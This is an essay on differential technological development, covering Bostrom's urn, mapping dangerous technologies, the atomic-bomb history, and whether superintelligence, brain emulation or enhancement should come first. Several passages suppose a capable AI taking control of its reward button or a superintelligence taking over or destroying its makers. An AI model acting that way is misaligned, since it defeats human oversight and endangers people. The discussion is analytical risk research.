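The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom turns to surveillance too soon. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, Ćirković proposes looking into the urn to find the black balls, presumably so that people can leave them there. Researchers would first work out the structure of the real tech tree, then assess each branch for its risks and for any way it could help stabilize civilization. Only then would anyone decide which branches to avoid. Ćirković thinks the first two steps are worth taking even if people never agree on the third.

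Part of the map would come from exploratory engineering, the study of devices that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. Ćirković associates it with the engineer K. Eric Drexler and finds precursors in the physicist Freeman Dyson and the writer Stanisław Lem. An exploratory engineer asks whether any physical law forbids a device and whether people could plausibly build it one day. If the answers are favourable, the device can go on the map long before anyone can make it. These answers don't show when it will be built or all the steps that lead to it, and they are only as good as the physics of the time. The calculations can also be wrong. Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 or so because scientists had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

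Ćirković defends the proposal with an analogy to car repair. A car has tens of thousands of parts, and repairing one looks as hopeless to its owner as restraining technology in general looks to Bostrom. A mechanic can repair it without knowing every part because he has a rough mental map of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

This is a fair argument for rough maps over complete ones, but the mechanic works on a car that somebody designed and can learn from similar cars that have broken down. A mapper of technology would have neither advantage, because the tech tree has no designer, there is only one of it, and nobody has yet seen a black ball.

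Ćirković himself raises a related objection. If nobody has predicted a technology, its links to present knowledge are probably indirect and tenuous, so the map is likely to be blank in the places that matter most. He replies that people have often been wrong to call things impossible. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, Orville Wright that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann, in 1949, that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof is on the sceptic, though he admits that the examples don't show the problem can be solved. Two of them are also awkward for him, because Wright and von Neumann knew their machines well and still misjudged what was only a few steps ahead.

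The methods he recommends have a similar limit. They combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations to score technologies against several criteria. This could help rank dangers already listed, but it's hard to see how it would add one nobody had thought of. A more modest map, covering the frontier and the next step or two beyond it, seems achievable, and Bostrom's warning about laser isotope separation is a small part of one. Even a good map would help only if people acted on it, a point Bostrom makes about risk assessment in general. Ćirković accepts that his proposal could count as risk assessment.

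### Tabarrok's urn, in which one technology can disarm another

Tabarrok still assumes that nobody knows a ball's colour before drawing it, but he no longer assumes that draws are independent. In his version, a ball already drawn can change the colour of those not yet drawn. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems would each make an engineered virus less dangerous. He also assumes that every black ball has at least one such antidote. If so, no technology is deadly in all circumstances. A civilization that acquired every possible technology at once would be safe, and only some orders of arrival would destroy it.

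He concludes that people should draw many balls at a time, because a danger and its antidote may then come out together. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, one of them black and another its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out first half the time. If they draw two batches of five, the two balls have a 4/9 chance of being in the same batch, and when they are in different batches, the antidote still comes first half the time. The chance that the antidote comes out with or before the black ball therefore rises to 4/9 + ½ × 5/9, or about 72%.

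The advantage is less certain in a technology tree. In the four-technology example, if people work on everything they can reach, they get P and Q together, then the danger D and the protection S together. But if S needs one more step after Q, D arrives before S, however many people are working. Working on many technologies at once helps when the protection takes no more steps to reach than the danger.

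The assumption about antidotes is also doubtful. Tabarrok supports it by arguing that harmless inventions outnumber black balls by hundreds of millions to one, but that ratio doesn't guarantee that any harmless invention will protect against a particular black ball. Bostrom allows that there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons, in which case the world would stay vulnerable to them permanently.

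One objection from readers who replied to the essay was that Tabarrok had treated Bostrom's analysis of surveillance as a recommendation. Tabarrok admitted to some loose wording but maintained that Bostrom does advocate surveillance for the purpose of preventing catastrophe. A more damaging objection was that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. Somebody may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. The critic who raised it also asked whether readers would feel confident about the following year if eight billion people discovered every possible technology tomorrow.

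Tabarrok answered that an antidote should mean something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger even if both appear together. If a virus costs $5 per infection, for example, the vaccine might have to cost $1 per dose. The argument about drawing balls together works under this definition, but it becomes much less likely that every black ball has an antidote. He also said he couldn't rule out technologies that are incompatible with civilization under any circumstances.

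A better argument against mapping, from Tabarrok, is that the danger may begin in basic science. If a nuclear war kills billions of people, quantum mechanics will have been a black ball, though nobody would have called it one when physicists were developing it.

### What physicists foresaw between 1933 and 1939

On 12 September 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In a recollection quoted by The New York Review of Books, he explained that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could keep a reaction going, but he did not see how to find such an element.

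*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives most of the dates that show who else foresaw part of what happened.

| What somebody foresaw | Who and when | When others established it | What the foresight changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with atomic weapons | H. G. Wells, in a novel of 1914 | 1945 | Helped Szilard to see what a chain reaction could mean |
| A chain reaction of neutrons | Szilard in 1933, Lev Landau in 1934 | 1939, when measurements showed that uranium releases enough neutrons | A secret patent, and later Szilard's campaign for secrecy |
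| Fission, the splitting of a nucleus into large pieces | Ida Noddack in 1934 | December 1938 | Almost nothing |

A bomb needed both fission and a chain reaction. By the end of 1934, Noddack had suggested fission and Szilard had proposed the chain reaction, but Noddack offered no proof and had little influence. Enrico Fermi's team was splitting uranium that year, but thought it was making new, heavier elements. A map of future technologies drawn in 1935 could have included the chain reaction and the bomb, but it would have left out fission. Szilard had said a chain reaction would be possible if a suitable element existed, and for four years nobody knew that one did.

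News of fission became public in January 1939, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer quickly thought of the chain reaction, all within about a week of one another. Szilard had thought of it more than five years earlier. They didn't all take it equally seriously. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi called the chain reaction a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi put the chance at 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% was not remote.

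No one could tell how far away the bomb was, either. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain the reaction. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a pound or two of fairly pure uranium-235 would be enough. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms (about 141 pounds) of enriched uranium.

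Szilard's warnings had mixed results. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, summarizes Katja Grace's investigation of the case. She found that his 1934 patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention. He had more success asking other scientists to keep their work secret. Fermi reluctantly did so, but Joliot-Curie refused, and in April 1939 his team published its measurement of the neutrons released in fission. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and began a project in the war office.

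In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt. Physics World credits their letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, but the more detailed accounts give it less credit. Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration. Ord describes three slow years that ended after a physicist from the British programme flew over to find out why the Americans were ignoring its results.

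The best case for Szilard's influence involves graphite, which can slow the neutrons in a reactor. He persuaded Fermi not to publish results showing that graphite worked well. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet scientists published correct figures in 1940 and the Germans apparently didn't notice, so publishing Fermi's results might have made no difference either. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, though it was far behind for other reasons.

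### Would a public map lead people to the danger?

Szilard was later glad that he hadn't begun his search for a chain reaction in Britain, Physics World reports, because it might have given Germany the bomb first. (Ord says he did start some experiments, without success.) Anyone mapping dangerous technologies faces the same problem, because finding out exactly where a danger lies can be most of the work of reaching it. Bostrom describes the dilemma this created for Szilard when he wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he explained why, but explaining spread the idea.

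The history of the atomic bomb suggests that even a vague map of future technologies could do harm. Ord considers the fact that atomic weapons were feasible one of the most important secrets of the war. Governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might take decades or never work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. A map that marked a technology as achievable and decisive would remove the same doubt for everyone who read it.

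Some published discoveries did little harm because rivals overlooked them. American physicists described the creation of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in a leading journal in 1940, and Soviet scientists grasped the article's importance only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium. A map of dangerous technologies could remove this protection, because its purpose is to bring scattered results together and show what they imply.

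Leaving the dangerous parts blank might not work either. Soviet scientists inferred in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945, the US government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions and concluded from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

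The easier a dangerous technology is to build, the more risk there is in publishing a map to it. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, so only a few governments could have followed a map to the bomb. Many more people could follow a map to a weapon that a small group could make in an ordinary laboratory, and that is the sort of black ball people would most want to be warned about. It would make sense to publish the protective branches in detail and show the dangerous ones to as few people as possible, though the dangerous ones would probably not stay secret for long. Ord estimates that key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough, even with security as tight as at the laboratory that designed the bomb.

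## Should superintelligence come before or after other powerful technologies?

If people can't identify every dangerous technology in advance, they may want something that protects them against dangers in general. Bostrom suggested superintelligence, which a 2002 paper of his put among the technologies most worth promoting, although he thought it was dangerous too. Many people at the time worried more about molecular nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom, and especially about tiny machines that could copy themselves and spread through the environment. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the vulnerable period between the first such machines and an adequate defence. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except by making it easier to copy human brains into computers, which might be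 a better route to superintelligence.

A year later, Bostrom made the argument more simply in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He assumed that people will probably build superintelligence at some point. If they develop nanotechnology first, they face the risks of both, whereas building superintelligence first may let them avoid the risks of nanotechnology. He concluded that they should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

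By his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had added several technologies to the list of dangers that superintelligence might remove, including synthetic biology, which could produce engineered pathogens. But he no longer wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Asteroids and volcanoes are so unlikely to end humanity in the next century that they give little reason to hurry. He argued that the date might not matter much for humanity's long-run survival, as long as superintelligence came before the other dangerous inventions.

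### Why order matters even if everything arrives

Suppose creating superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, developing nanotechnology has a 10% chance, and neither changes the other's risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, whichever comes first. The order matters only if the first technology changes the risk of the second.

Let the step risk of superintelligence be *s* and that of nanotechnology be *n*, and let *k* be the share of *n* that remains once a superintelligence exists. The chance of survival is (1 − *s*)(1 − *n*) if nanotechnology comes first and (1 − *s*)(1 − *kn*) if superintelligence comes first. Putting superintelligence first therefore raises the chance of survival by (1 − *s*)(1 − *k*)*n*. The table uses the same invented risks.

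| Order and effect | Chance of surviving both | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 0.9 × 0.8 | 28% |
| Superintelligence first, removing nine-tenths of the nanotechnology risk | 0.8 × 0.99 | 21% |
| The same, but hurrying raises the risk of superintelligence to 30% | 0.7 × 0.99 | 31% |
| Superintelligence first, raising the nanotechnology risk by half | 0.8 × 0.85 | 32% |

As long as *k* is below 1, developing superintelligence first is better, however large *s* is. This is why Bostrom could say there might be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology of all. But the advantage shrinks as *s* grows, because superintelligence can protect people from nanotechnology only if it hasn't already killed them. At *s* = 90%, developing superintelligence first lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point.

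### Would superintelligence make the other dangers smaller?

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. In that case *k* is above 1, and the argument favors developing superintelligence after the other technologies. He also wonders how much people's views about which technologies are protective depend on what they have been hearing about. In 2002 many people were publicly worried about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence, and now the reverse is true. Still, he has gradually come to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will be essential.

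Nielsen's objection is stronger if there are several rival superintelligences than if there is only one. Bostrom expects superintelligence to remove the risks of war and technology races mainly if it forms a singleton, meaning a single top-level decision-maker that no rival can oppose. A singleton has nobody to fight, so the balance between attack and defence matters much less. If several governments each had a superintelligence, they could still build new weapons against one another, and the ordering argument doesn't show that the defenders would win. The ordering argument is therefore strongest if one system, or whoever controls it, has enormous power over everyone else.

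A second objection is that researchers will build many less capable systems on the way to superintelligence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility of AI compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. The past century's progress included both penicillin and the atomic bomb. An AI that was very good at biology or chemistry, but far from superintelligent, could make new weapons possible before anyone had a superintelligence to defend against them.

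Bostrom calls such a connection a technology coupling, meaning that developing one technology strongly tends to bring about another, either as a step on the way or as an obvious next step. In the four-technology tree, this kind of AI is like P, which brings both the danger and the protection nearer. This is probably the most serious objection to Bostrom's preferred order, because it suggests that people may be unable to achieve it. But it doesn't show that superintelligence should come late, because once AI has brought the other dangers close, a long wait for protection could be worse than a short one.

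The third objection is that the time before superintelligence arrives is useful. Bostrom made this point himself in 2014. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem (how to make sure a superintelligence does what its makers intend), and most of the best ideas about it were no more than about a decade old. Institutions might also improve, and countries might get better at avoiding races. Given the other figures above, if hurrying to put superintelligence first raises its risk from 20% to more than about 27%, the added risk outweighs the benefit of the better order.

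This objection loses force if the world is already in great danger without superintelligence. In *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace reports an argument for this from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of a civilization that has spread among them, so something must usually stop life from spreading that far. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future, it probably isn't a superintelligence that takes over, because such a superintelligence would spread through space and be just as visible. The danger would then be something else, quite possibly something that arrives before AI. But the obstacle may lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins. Readers also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising the universe. The argument is a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but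 only a weak reason to hurry the development of superintelligence.

### McAleese's comparison of the risks

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to work out when delay lowers the total risk. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety work would lower this by about one percentage point. For the other risks he used Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. The last column spreads each risk evenly over the century.

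| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe this century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.003% together |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.02% |

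The first three rows are state risks, which total about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese thinks that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

The last three rows are mostly step risks from future technologies. They add up to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% estimate for AI. McAleese concludes that if these risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, building superintelligence sooner might lower the total risk. If they are smaller or shrinking, delay would probably be better.

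But comparing the totals is misleading, because a year's delay adds only the danger that arrives in that year. Even with the step risks included, that averages less than 0.1% a year, while a year of safety work reduces risk by one percentage point. On McAleese's own numbers, then, the benefit of delay is more than ten times the added risk. The answer would change if a dangerous technology were about to arrive. If all the risk from engineered pandemics fell within a single year, delaying superintelligence through that year could add more than three percentage points of risk, as much as three years of safety work would remove.

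The assumption that risk falls by one percentage point a year is the weakest part of the analysis. A reader doubted that reducing the risk from 50% to 49% would take about as long as reducing it from 2% to 1%. McAleese answered that diminishing returns might be offset by a growing number of researchers and better knowledge of what the first superintelligence would look like. He later added a curve in which progress slows. He also assumed, more or less by definition, that a superintelligence with the right goals would remove nearly all other risks. Another reader replied that governments with different interests might go to war against it, especially if it was only moderately superhuman. McAleese agreed that the risk of conflict could rise around that time.

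His most useful suggestion is that people can change the order by slowing the other dangerous technologies instead of hurrying AI, so superintelligence could come first even if it comes late.

### Copying brains before building AI

Some people who accept that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology want something else to come before superintelligence. One candidate is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from imitation. A language model trained on somebody's diary might write just as they do, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would work the way the original brain does, so it would either have the memory or report that it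 didn't.

Bostrom (2014) considers three reasons why emulations might be safer than AI, and finds all of them doubtful:

- People have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. But they have no experience of human minds that somebody has copied, speeded up and modified.
- An emulation might inherit human motives. But a slightly inaccurate copy might not, and human beings can be selfish and cruel, particularly when they have a chance of great power.
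- The takeoff, the rise from human-level ability to superintelligence, might be slower. But it isn't clear why it should be, and Grace thinks there is a particular reason to expect abrupt progress with emulations. A model of a brain may well be nearly useless until the last missing piece is in place.

Research on emulation could also lead to AI. Long before anyone can copy a whole brain, neuroscientists may learn enough about its circuits for engineers to build neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without reproducing a person. Bostrom thinks this may be especially unsafe because its makers could copy parts of the brain without understanding them, as with an emulation, but the result would not have human motives by default. Someone who pursued emulation because it seemed the best outcome could therefore end up with the worst one, and would then have done better to support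 ordinary AI.

Developing emulations first would mean facing two dangerous transitions instead of one, because AI would still come later, whereas advanced AI would make emulations obsolete for most purposes. Suppose the risk from AI is 20%, and having emulations first would halve it. Emulation first is then safer only if the risk from emulation itself, *w*, is below about 11%, since (1 − *w*) × 0.9 must be greater than 0.8. If the risk from AI were 50%, *w* could be as high as 33%, but if it were 5%, *w* would have to be below 2.6%. This is why Bostrom thinks developing emulations first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about facing AI without them.

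Brain emulations might make the second transition, from emulations to AI, safer by giving the leading team more time to think. Bostrom imagines a team with a six-month lead whose emulations run 100,000 times faster than a human brain. The emulations could work on the control problem for the equivalent of 50,000 years before anyone caught up.

He concludes that promoting emulation is most attractive to somebody who

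- is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for AI;
- isn't too worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, or a world with several competing superintelligences;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes; and
- wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

### How far away is brain emulation?

Brain emulation has advanced a good deal since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but these don't show how the neurons behave, and nobody has yet recorded every signal from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain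 at once. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about a million times as many as a fruit fly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons. AI is making the correction much cheaper, but the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts a human emulation a few decades away.

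*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo whose author worked on it with an AI model, is more pessimistic about what such an emulation could do. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of a roundworm. It can reproduce basic movements but can't learn, because the strengths of the connections between its neurons are fixed. To learn, an emulation would need the rules by which these connections change over hours and days, and nobody knows those rules well enough. Drugs and small genetic differences noticeably alter human memory and personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave like a drunk or insane person.

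The memo forecasts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, which would be well before human emulation. Even with superintelligent AI's help, emulation would probably take at least another year or so, because researchers would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a physical brain. Bostrom's condition that the two technologies be due at about the same time is no longer plausible.

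Emulations would also be slow and expensive. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour to run. A frontier language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at that rate. The author thinks an emulation could feasibly run about five times as fast as a human brain. At that speed, Bostrom's team with a six-month lead would get two and a half years of thinking instead of 50,000 years.

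Machine learning's lead weakens one objection to emulation research, which is that it could produce neuromorphic AI before it produces emulations. If AI is coming soon anyway, neuroscience has little time to speed it up. The author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. That risk is therefore much smaller than it looked in 2014, but so is the chance that emulations will arrive in time to be useful.

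According to the memo, emulations could matter only if the world agreed to stop developing AI while people built them. Suppose building them takes *T* months and the agreement has a constant monthly hazard rate *h* of collapse. Finishing Δ months earlier then raises the chance that emulations arrive before the collapse by about Δ*h*e^(−*hT*), which is largest when *h* = 1/*T*. The memo assumes *T* is 12 months and estimates that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months. The benefit is then at most 0.3/(12e), or 0.9 percentage points, and only in a world that has both such an agreement and a real use for emulations, which the memo considers about 1% likely. These numbers are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for building emulations before AI to be realistic without a long halt to AI development.

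### Making people more intelligent first

Human cognitive enhancement, for example through genetic selection, is another technology that it might be better to develop before superintelligence. More intelligent people would probably make faster progress on both AI and AI safety. If both sped up equally, the same safety work would be done before superintelligence arrived, only in fewer years. But Bostrom expects enhancement to help safety more. Engineers can build AI largely by trial and error, whereas he thinks the control problem calls for foresight and abstract reasoning, because nobody can practise on a real superintelligence. More intelligent people might also see the problem's importance sooner.

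This argument is weaker if safety researchers can also use trial and error. McAleese agrees that enhancement might be beneficial on balance, but suggests getting some of the same benefits now by turning safety problems into concrete tests and dividing hard problems among more researchers. Enhancement also has dangers, and one of his readers asked what would happen if the enhanced people had different values or came to dominate everyone else.

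In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to work on superintelligence and suggest using the time to enhance people until they are intelligent enough to solve the problem. Unlike emulation, enhancement would not require copying a brain, and it seems much less likely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The main difficulty is that children born through genetic selection would need about twenty years to grow up and train as researchers, so the halt would have to last at least that long unless somebody finds a way to enhance adults.

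## Can anyone change the order in which technologies arrive?

A twenty-year halt to AI would be a drastic way to let something else come first. Bostrom proposed a milder approach in *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that introduced differential technological development. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of anything with large commercial potential, because no ban is completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little cheating does only a little harm, but not for self-copying nanotechnology, because one breach could kill everyone. People can still affect how fast each technology develops, and possibly which comes first, so Bostrom wanted them to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would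 mean working more on vaccines, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons as much as possible.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. Bostrom's definition sorts technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones, whereas theirs concerns how one technology changes the risk from another. Where people find such a pair, they should try to change the timing of one relative to the other. Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

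- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is but reduces the harm it can do, as a vaccine does for an engineered virus.
- A substitute offers much the same benefits with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

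A substitute doesn't fit the four-technology tree well, because it may remove the reason for building the dangerous technology. People also have to use a protection once they have it. The armed forces resented the nuclear locks, and according to one account Sandberg cites, officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

To change the order, people need to foresee what a technology will do and be able to affect when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. They add that the approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread, as clean energy has done long after the world came to depend on fossil fuels.

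### Putting speeds on the four-technology tree

In the four-technology tree, the danger D needs only P, while the protection S needs both P and Q. Given a speed for each technology, we can calculate the chance that S arrives before D.

Suppose researchers find any technology within reach at a constant rate, which works like a hazard rate. When two technologies are within reach, the chance that a given one comes first is its share of their combined rate. If all the rates are equal, every such race is even. P and Q are within reach at the start, so there are two ways for S to precede D:

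- Q comes first (½). P must come next, and then S beats D (½). The chance of this is ½ × ½ = 1/4.
- P comes first (½). Q beats D (½), and then S beats D (½). The chance of this is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

Together these make 3/8. If work on Q goes twice as fast, Q comes first with probability 2/3, and the first route contributes 2/3 × ½ = 1/3. On the second route, P comes first (1/3), Q beats D (2/3) and S beats D (½), which adds 1/9. The total rises to 4/9. If work on P goes twice as fast instead, the first route contributes 1/3 × ½ = 1/6 and the second 2/3 × ½ × ½ = 1/6, so the total falls to 1/3. Writing p, q, d and s for the four rates, the general formula is

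Pr(S before D) = s/(s + d) × q/(p + q) × (1 + p/(d + q)).

The table also gives the expected exposure, which is the average time that D exists without S, counted as zero when S comes first. The figures assume that each technology takes an average of ten years to find once it is within reach. With equal rates, there is a 1/4 chance that D arrives before both Q and S, and a 3/8 chance that it arrives after Q but before S. The expected exposure is therefore 1/4 × 20 + 3/8 × 10 = 8.75 years.

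| What changes | Chance that S precedes D | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 (37.5%) | 8.75 years |
| Q goes twice as fast | 4/9 (44%) | 6.1 years |
| P goes twice as fast | 1/3 (33%) | 10 years |
| S goes twice as fast | 1/2 (50%) | 5 years |
| D goes half as fast | 5/9 (56%) | 6.1 years |
| Everything goes twice as fast | 3/8 (37.5%) | 4.4 years |

Speeding up research on P makes it less likely that the protection (S) arrives before the danger (D), because D needs only P, while S also needs Q. If Q already existed, the speed of P would not affect the order. Research on P looks neutral because D and S need it equally, and Bostrom's 2002 paper describes developments that advance attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage over its enemies. But nobody can tell whether basic research is neutral without knowing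 what else the protection still lacks.

Speeding up work on Q also can't raise the chance that S comes first above one half, because D and S still have to race once P arrives. To exceed that, people have to speed up S or slow down D. Slowing D gives the best chance of having the protection first, while speeding up S gives a shorter exposure. The order matters more if D is likely to do its damage immediately, and the length of exposure matters more if the danger accumulates year by year. Doubling every speed shortens the exposure most but, as before, doesn't change the chance that S comes first.

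### Researchers who want different things

Real rates of progress depend on what researchers want. Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) describes a game that several groups play on a tech tree of AI research. They unlock a technology faster if it is strongly connected to what they already have. Some nodes on the tree are kinds of superintelligence, with the good kinds in yellow and the others in red. The hastiest researchers start to build one as soon as it becomes possible. The aim is for humanity to reach a yellow node before a red one.

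Some players are curious and want to unlock as many nodes as possible. Others want to be the first to reach a green node, which stands for a profitable product. A third group heads for the nearest superintelligence without checking whether it is red or yellow. The rest want a yellow node but are hard to coordinate with. Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path to a yellow node that doesn't pass close to a red one. A weak player can't choose the path, so it should work out which approach to AI will probably dominate and do research that would favour the yellow nodes within that approach.

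In this game, a technology is good if getting it for free would improve the chance of winning, given how the other players behave. Steiner calls a technology dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. The term usually means that the technology itself has two uses, as nuclear technology can produce both electricity and bombs. P is dual-use in Steiner's sense even if nobody could hurt anyone with P alone.

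His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people judge a model's answers and engineers train the model to give answers people prefer. The researcher Paul Christiano worked on RLHF to advance alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. Companies later adopted it for profit, and it proved very useful to them because many tasks are easier to judge than to specify. RLHF therefore opened up green nodes for OpenAI and may have brought superintelligence nearer.

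One defence of RLHF is that most people use it for its original purpose. Another is that a method good enough to make bad AI work should be good enough for good AI too. Steiner mostly accepts these arguments but points out a remaining danger. Suppose a person rewards an AI by pressing a button. While the AI is weak, it gets its reward by doing what the person wants, but a much more capable AI might plan to take control of the button. So the method can make larger systems worth building before anybody knows how to make them safe.

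On the four-technology tree, RLHF would be P, and Q would be a way to stop the AI from going after the button. If work on RLHF doubles the speed of P and doesn't affect Q, the chance that protection comes first falls from 3/8 to 1/3. But if experience with RLHF also helps researchers find Q twice as fast, the chance rises to 5/12. So people who disagree about whether RLHF was a good idea may agree that it hastened AI but disagree about how much anyone learned from it about controlling more capable systems.

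The side effects of one safety researcher's work can matter even though many other people work on AI. Steiner estimated that there were roughly 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers, but the relevant comparison is with people doing similar work. A major machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness (how well a system copes with unusual inputs), so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that year's contribution. Few of those papers were relevant to superintelligence, and Steiner guessed that the effective number of competitors was closer to ten. He advises researchers to accept some dual use but think a few steps ahead, and sometimes to turn down research that seems safe and profitable.

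### Experts disagree about what is protective

A player in Steiner's game can see which nodes are yellow, but Nielsen found that well-informed people often can't agree on how to classify real technologies. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help people keep up with AI. Others said they are obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to influence people's minds.

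Missile shields are another example. Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme was meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts thought it would make war more likely because it would weaken the threat of retaliation, as submarine tracking would in Bostrom's example. The rival might also do something rash before the shield was finished. People also disagree about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some see it as protection against global warming, while the climate scientist Alan Robock warns that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon. Bostrom recommended surveillance in 2002 as a way to reduce many risks, but to Nielsen it seems more likely to increase risk by default.

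Sandberg replies that judgements can be unreliable in general but sound in particular cases. He admits that some mistakes have been spectacular. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. But it's fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and that a new, long-lived poison is bad. A technology is easier to judge if its danger follows from its defining feature, as the destructive power of nuclear weapons follows from the energy of nuclear reactions. It also helps if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly.

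This answers the objection for some technologies but not for AI as a whole, since Sandberg himself expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies. People can avoid some of the difficulty by judging specific forms of a technology. For example, Bostrom's warning about geoengineering concerned forms that would let individuals change the climate on their own, so someone could agree with it and still support a form that only governments working together could use.

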